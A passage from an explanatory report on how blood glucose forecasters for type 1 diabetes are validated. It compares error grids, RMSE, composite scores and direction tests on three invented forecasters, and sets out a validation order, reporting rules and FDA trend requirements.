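| C | Would prompt unnecessary treatment | Likely to affect the outcome |
| D | Misses a low or high value | Could carry significant medical risk |
| E | Confuses low with high | Could be dangerous |

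The Parkes descriptions come from *Blood glucose forecasting from temporal and static information in children with T1D*. The numerical boundaries in *R/ega.R*, open-source code for both grids, put the forecast of 200 for a glucose of 240 in zone A on both. They put the forecast of 100 for a glucose of 60 in zone D on the Clarke grid and zone C on the Parkes grid for type 1 diabetes.

The zones have sharp boundaries. On the Clarke grid, a forecast of 100 mg/dL is in zone B if glucose turns out to be 71 and in zone D if it turns out to be 69, a difference well within sensor error.

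Error grids and RMSE can rank forecasters differently. *Long-Term Glucose Forecasting Using a Physiological Model and Deconvolution* tested four forecasters on ten adults with type 1 diabetes, using a simplified Clarke grid. At 60 minutes, the forecaster with the highest RMSE (34.9 mg/dL) had the fewest forecasts in zone D (2.5%), while the one with the lowest RMSE (30.4 mg/dL) had 2.7%. This 0.2-point gap is small compared with the variation between people. Namazi and Shakeri found a wider gap in the iLet pump trial. The network trained with the Glimmer loss had the highest RMSE of seven trained forecasters (27.9 mg/dL) and the smallest share of forecasts in Parkes zones C to E (1.06%).

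Developers often report the combined share of forecasts in zones A and B, but a high share is easy to achieve. In the study of ten adults, the best two-hour forecaster had an RMSE of 40 mg/dL, yet 95% of its forecasts fell in those two zones.

Error grids also score each pair separately, so they cannot show whether the forecast rose and fell as the patient's glucose did. De Bois and colleagues used an extended grid that also checks whether successive predictions are coherent, and classifies each one as accurate, a benign error or an erroneous prediction. *The Diabetes Technology Society Error Grid and Trend Accuracy Matrix* (Klonoff et al., 2024) added a separate matrix for the rate of change. According to Healio (2025), this matrix assigns high risk when a sensor substantially underestimates a rise and extreme risk when it substantially overestimates one, presumably because the person might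 then take too much insulin. In the combined data, 73% of sensor trends matched the reference, so a trend test for forecasts has to allow for errors in the sensor's own trends.

Jeffries and colleagues include the newer grid in their benchmark and also score forecasts separately after meals and after insulin corrections. These separate scores reveal weaknesses that an overall average hides, but they do not test the response to a changed dose.

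### Whether the scores track treatment decisions

*Evaluating Prediction of Continuous Clinical Values*, published in *Methods of Information in Medicine* in 2022, examined whether common scores reflect a forecast's effect on care. The researchers combined an ensemble Kalman filter with four models: a simple decay toward the patient's mean, a short and a long version of the ultradian model, and the meal model. They tested these on nine neurological intensive-care patients, selected from those with at least 20 glucose readings a day. Some runs did not converge, and the researchers scored each of the remaining 29 on 13 metrics.

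| Basis of the metric | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Glucose in mg/dL | RMSE |
| Glucose on a scale that reflects clinical cost | RMSE, largest cost, average cost, error in the highest value, error in the lowest value |
| The hospital's insulin guideline | Difference in insulin rate, emergency glucose, pausing insulin, notifying a physician |
| Parkes grid | Average zone, root-mean-square zone, worst zone |

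For the guideline metrics, they applied the hospital's treatment rules twice, once to the measured values and once to the forecasts. For example, a first glucose value of 220 mg/dL starts insulin at 2 units an hour, and a fall to 190 mg/dL at the next reading reduces the rate to 1 unit an hour. They then recorded the largest difference between the two series of treatments.

RMSE and the Parkes scores correlate more strongly with each other than with the difference in insulin rate. The correlations, calculated from the 29 runs in the results table, are about 0.81 between RMSE and the root-mean-square Parkes zone, 0.53 between RMSE and the difference in insulin rate, and 0.50 between the Parkes zone and that difference.

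In some runs, a lower RMSE came with a larger error in the insulin rate. One run with an RMSE of 31 mg/dL led to an insulin rate that was wrong by up to 4.5 units an hour. Another had an RMSE of 76 mg/dL, and its forecasts came close to zero at one point, but its insulin rate was wrong by at most 4 units an hour. For patient 5, the long ultradian model had a much higher RMSE than the meal model (53 against 30) but a slightly smaller error in insulin rate (3.25 against 3.5). The ultradian model was wrong about emergency glucose for that patient and the meal model was not, so the guideline metrics also conflicted with each other.

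The researchers also ran a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that explain the variation in many metrics. With two factors, the metrics separated into those that emphasize errors at low glucose and those that emphasize errors at high glucose. The differences in insulin rate and in pausing insulin formed a third factor. The researchers suggest that RMSE on the clinical scale, the error in the highest value and the difference in insulin rate may together cover most of the variation. They conclude that developers cannot assume that either RMSE or the Parkes grid reflects the effect on care, and should measure actual effects once forecasters enter practice.

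This evidence is suggestive but imprecise. Several runs came from the same patient, so there are far fewer than 29 independent results. One bad hour can determine a score based on the largest difference, and another hospital's guideline might give different values. The study had no outcomes to check any of the metrics against.

Researchers also disagree about what RMSE emphasizes. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Blood Glucose Level Prediction in Type 1 Diabetes* recommends it when missed highs and lows are the main concern, because squaring penalizes large errors. The 2022 study warns that RMSE emphasizes high glucose and does not reflect the importance of lows. Both points have some truth, because squaring does penalize large errors, but errors can be much larger at 300 mg/dL than at 60.

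### A composite score

*Blood Glucose Prediction Algorithms Require Clinically Relevant Performance Criteria Beyond Accuracy* (Wolff, Schaathun and colleagues, 2025) combines three measures into one number, the composite glucose prediction metric: RMSE; temporal gain, which is higher when a forecast anticipates changes earlier; and a geometric mean that summarizes how well the forecaster predicts high and low glucose.

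Wolff and colleagues compared five methods on the OhioT1DM dataset: repeating the last glucose reading, extending the recent trend, a regression, the same kind of regression with a loss that emphasizes dangerous values, and a physiological model. The data-driven method with the lowest RMSE predicted high and low glucose episodes poorly, which they attribute to the large share of readings in the target range. The regression with the modified loss predicted these episodes better.

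They also used Pareto analysis, which discards a model only if another is at least as good on every component and better on at least one. This avoids choosing weights, but it can leave several models with very different faults. None of the three components measures the response to a changed dose, so a model could do well on all of them and still predict that more insulin raises glucose.

### Three forecasters on every test

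Take the earlier patient whose glucose swings between 65 and 125 mg/dL every two hours, with a sensor reading every five minutes. In a simulator, one extra unit of insulin lowers this patient's glucose by 10 mg/dL after an hour. Three invented forecasters make different mistakes:

- The flat forecaster always predicts 95 mg/dL and ignores insulin.
- The mistimed forecaster predicts the full rhythm 30 minutes late. It predicts a fall of 9 mg/dL for each extra unit.
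- The reversed forecaster predicts the full rhythm only 10 minutes late. It predicts a rise of 20 mg/dL for each extra unit.

Suppose that all three also estimate plasma insulin, and that every estimate is within its limits.

| Test | Perfect score | Flat | Mistimed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE (mg/dL) | 0 | 21.2 | 30.0 | 11.0 |
| Glucose or insulin outside limits | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
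| Variance ratio | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Power ratio at two hours | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Distance between distributions (mg/dL) | 0 | 21.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Time lag (minutes) | 0 | undefined | 30 | 10 |
| Forecasts in Clarke zone D | 0% | 21% | 17% | 0% |
| Readings below 70 forecast as below 70 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Direction test that accepts no change | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Direction test that requires a fall | pass | fail | pass | fail |
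| Response ratio | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | −2 |
| Error in the effect of one unit (mg/dL) | 0 | 10 | 1 | 30 |

The reversed forecaster is best or tied for best on the first eight tests, including RMSE and the error grid, but it is also the most dangerous for dosing. If glucose is 65 and a program uses this forecaster to find the dose that would raise it to 95, the program will choose 1.5 units of insulin. Other things being equal, that dose will lower glucose to 50.

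The mistimed forecaster does better on the direction tests, but it predicts 95 mg/dL when glucose reaches its low of 65. Half an hour later, when glucose is back at 95 and rising, it predicts the low.

Combining two tests does not necessarily help. A developer who rejects every forecaster that fails the lenient direction test and then picks the one with the lowest RMSE will choose the flat one, which never warns of a low and cannot be used to compare doses.

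A weighted sum has the same weakness. If the score is RMSE plus $w$ times the error in the effect of one unit, the reversed forecaster is best when $w$ is below about 0.5, the flat one between about 0.5 and 1, and the mistimed one above about 1. Counting the tests each forecaster wins also fails, because the mistimed and reversed forecasters are each best or joint best on eight of the twelve, and that count depends on how many versions of each test the developer includes. Pareto analysis over all twelve tests would discard none of the three forecasters.

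### When a test becomes a target

Each of these tests is also a proxy that developers can satisfy without improving the forecast. Clipping removes every value outside the limits. Adding a two-hour wave with an arbitrary starting point to the flat forecast gives it a perfect variance ratio, the right frequency and the right distribution, but doubles the expected MSE and adds no information about the patient. A developer could make the reversed forecaster pass the strict direction test by subtracting 21 mg/dL from its forecast for every extra unit. The forecaster would then predict a fall of 1 mg/dL per unit, a tenth of the true effect.

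Picking the forecaster that scores best on a safety test tends to overstate its performance, even if nobody cheats. Suppose a team compares 20 forecasters that all have a true recall of 70%, using 32 episodes of low glucose, the number of test episodes after a bolus in one of the trials described earlier. Each measured recall will have a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points from chance alone. If the results are independent, the best of the 20 will show a recall of about 85% on average, but its recall on new episodes will average 70%. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law, and it affects safety tests as much as MSE.

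A test is also less informative if developers trained or tuned the forecaster to pass it, because a network can learn to handle the tested changes without learning to handle others.

### An order for validation

A sensible procedure starts before training, when the developers write down the intended use, the limits for every state and parameter, the treatment changes they will test, and the smallest and largest acceptable responses. If they set these after seeing the results, they can easily choose limits that their favorite model happens to meet. The limits should be fairly wide because patients differ and, as the intensive-care study found, very narrow limits can worsen good forecasts.

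The developers then discard every model that breaks a limit and choose the most accurate of the rest. Because the limits are applied first, higher accuracy cannot make up for a reversed response, and the developers may find that no model is acceptable. If dosing support requires a response ratio between 0.5 and 2 and a lag of at most 15 minutes, all three invented forecasters fail. For a passive alarm, a team might drop the response requirement and consider the reversed forecaster, as long as the app cannot show users a curve for a planned bolus.

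Teams should keep some tests and some patients out of model selection entirely. Holding back a test of a different kind of treatment change is particularly useful. In Namazi and Shakeri's simulations, ARIMAX's responses to bolus insulin were mostly correct, but its response to basal insulin was reversed. A team that selected ARIMAX for its bolus responses would have discovered this error only by testing basal insulin separately. Once a team changes the model in response to a held-back test, that test has become part of selection, and the team needs a new one.

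Models that generate whole trajectories also need a calibration check. Stanford HAI's *Why 'Zero-Shot' Clinical Predictions Are Risky* (2026) discusses models that simulate a patient's future medical record many times and estimate an event's risk from how often it occurs. These estimates can be wrong even when the simulations are plausible, so the article calls for checking that an event with a predicted risk of 30% happens to about 30% of such patients. It also recommends testing models on fundamentally different patient populations without retraining, and checking whether they rely on administrative shortcuts such as discharge codes. A model that exploits treatment confounding in glucose records relies on a similar shortcut.

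Monitoring has to continue after deployment, because treatment policies change. A hospital can track range violations, variance ratios and missed lows every month, and repeat the direction tests after each model update. It should also record what staff or patients did after each alarm, because otherwise a low that someone prevented by eating will look like a false alarm.

### Reporting rules and regulation

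The *TRIPOD+AI statement*, which replaced the 2015 TRIPOD checklist, is a 27-item checklist for studies that develop or evaluate a clinical prediction model, whether by regression or machine learning. It aims to make reporting complete, accurate and transparent so that readers can better judge a model. However, a reporting checklist does not make a model safe. A study could describe its methods completely and still present a model that predicts insulin will raise blood glucose.

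US regulators have considered more than average error in glucose sensors. David Klonoff, one of the developers of the trend matrix, said the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required sensors to have only a minimal number of trend readings in the high- and extreme-risk zones, Healio reports. Because this requirement concerns measured trends, a sensor can meet it while the forecaster that uses its readings still predicts the wrong response to a dose. The forecaster therefore needs its own direction test.
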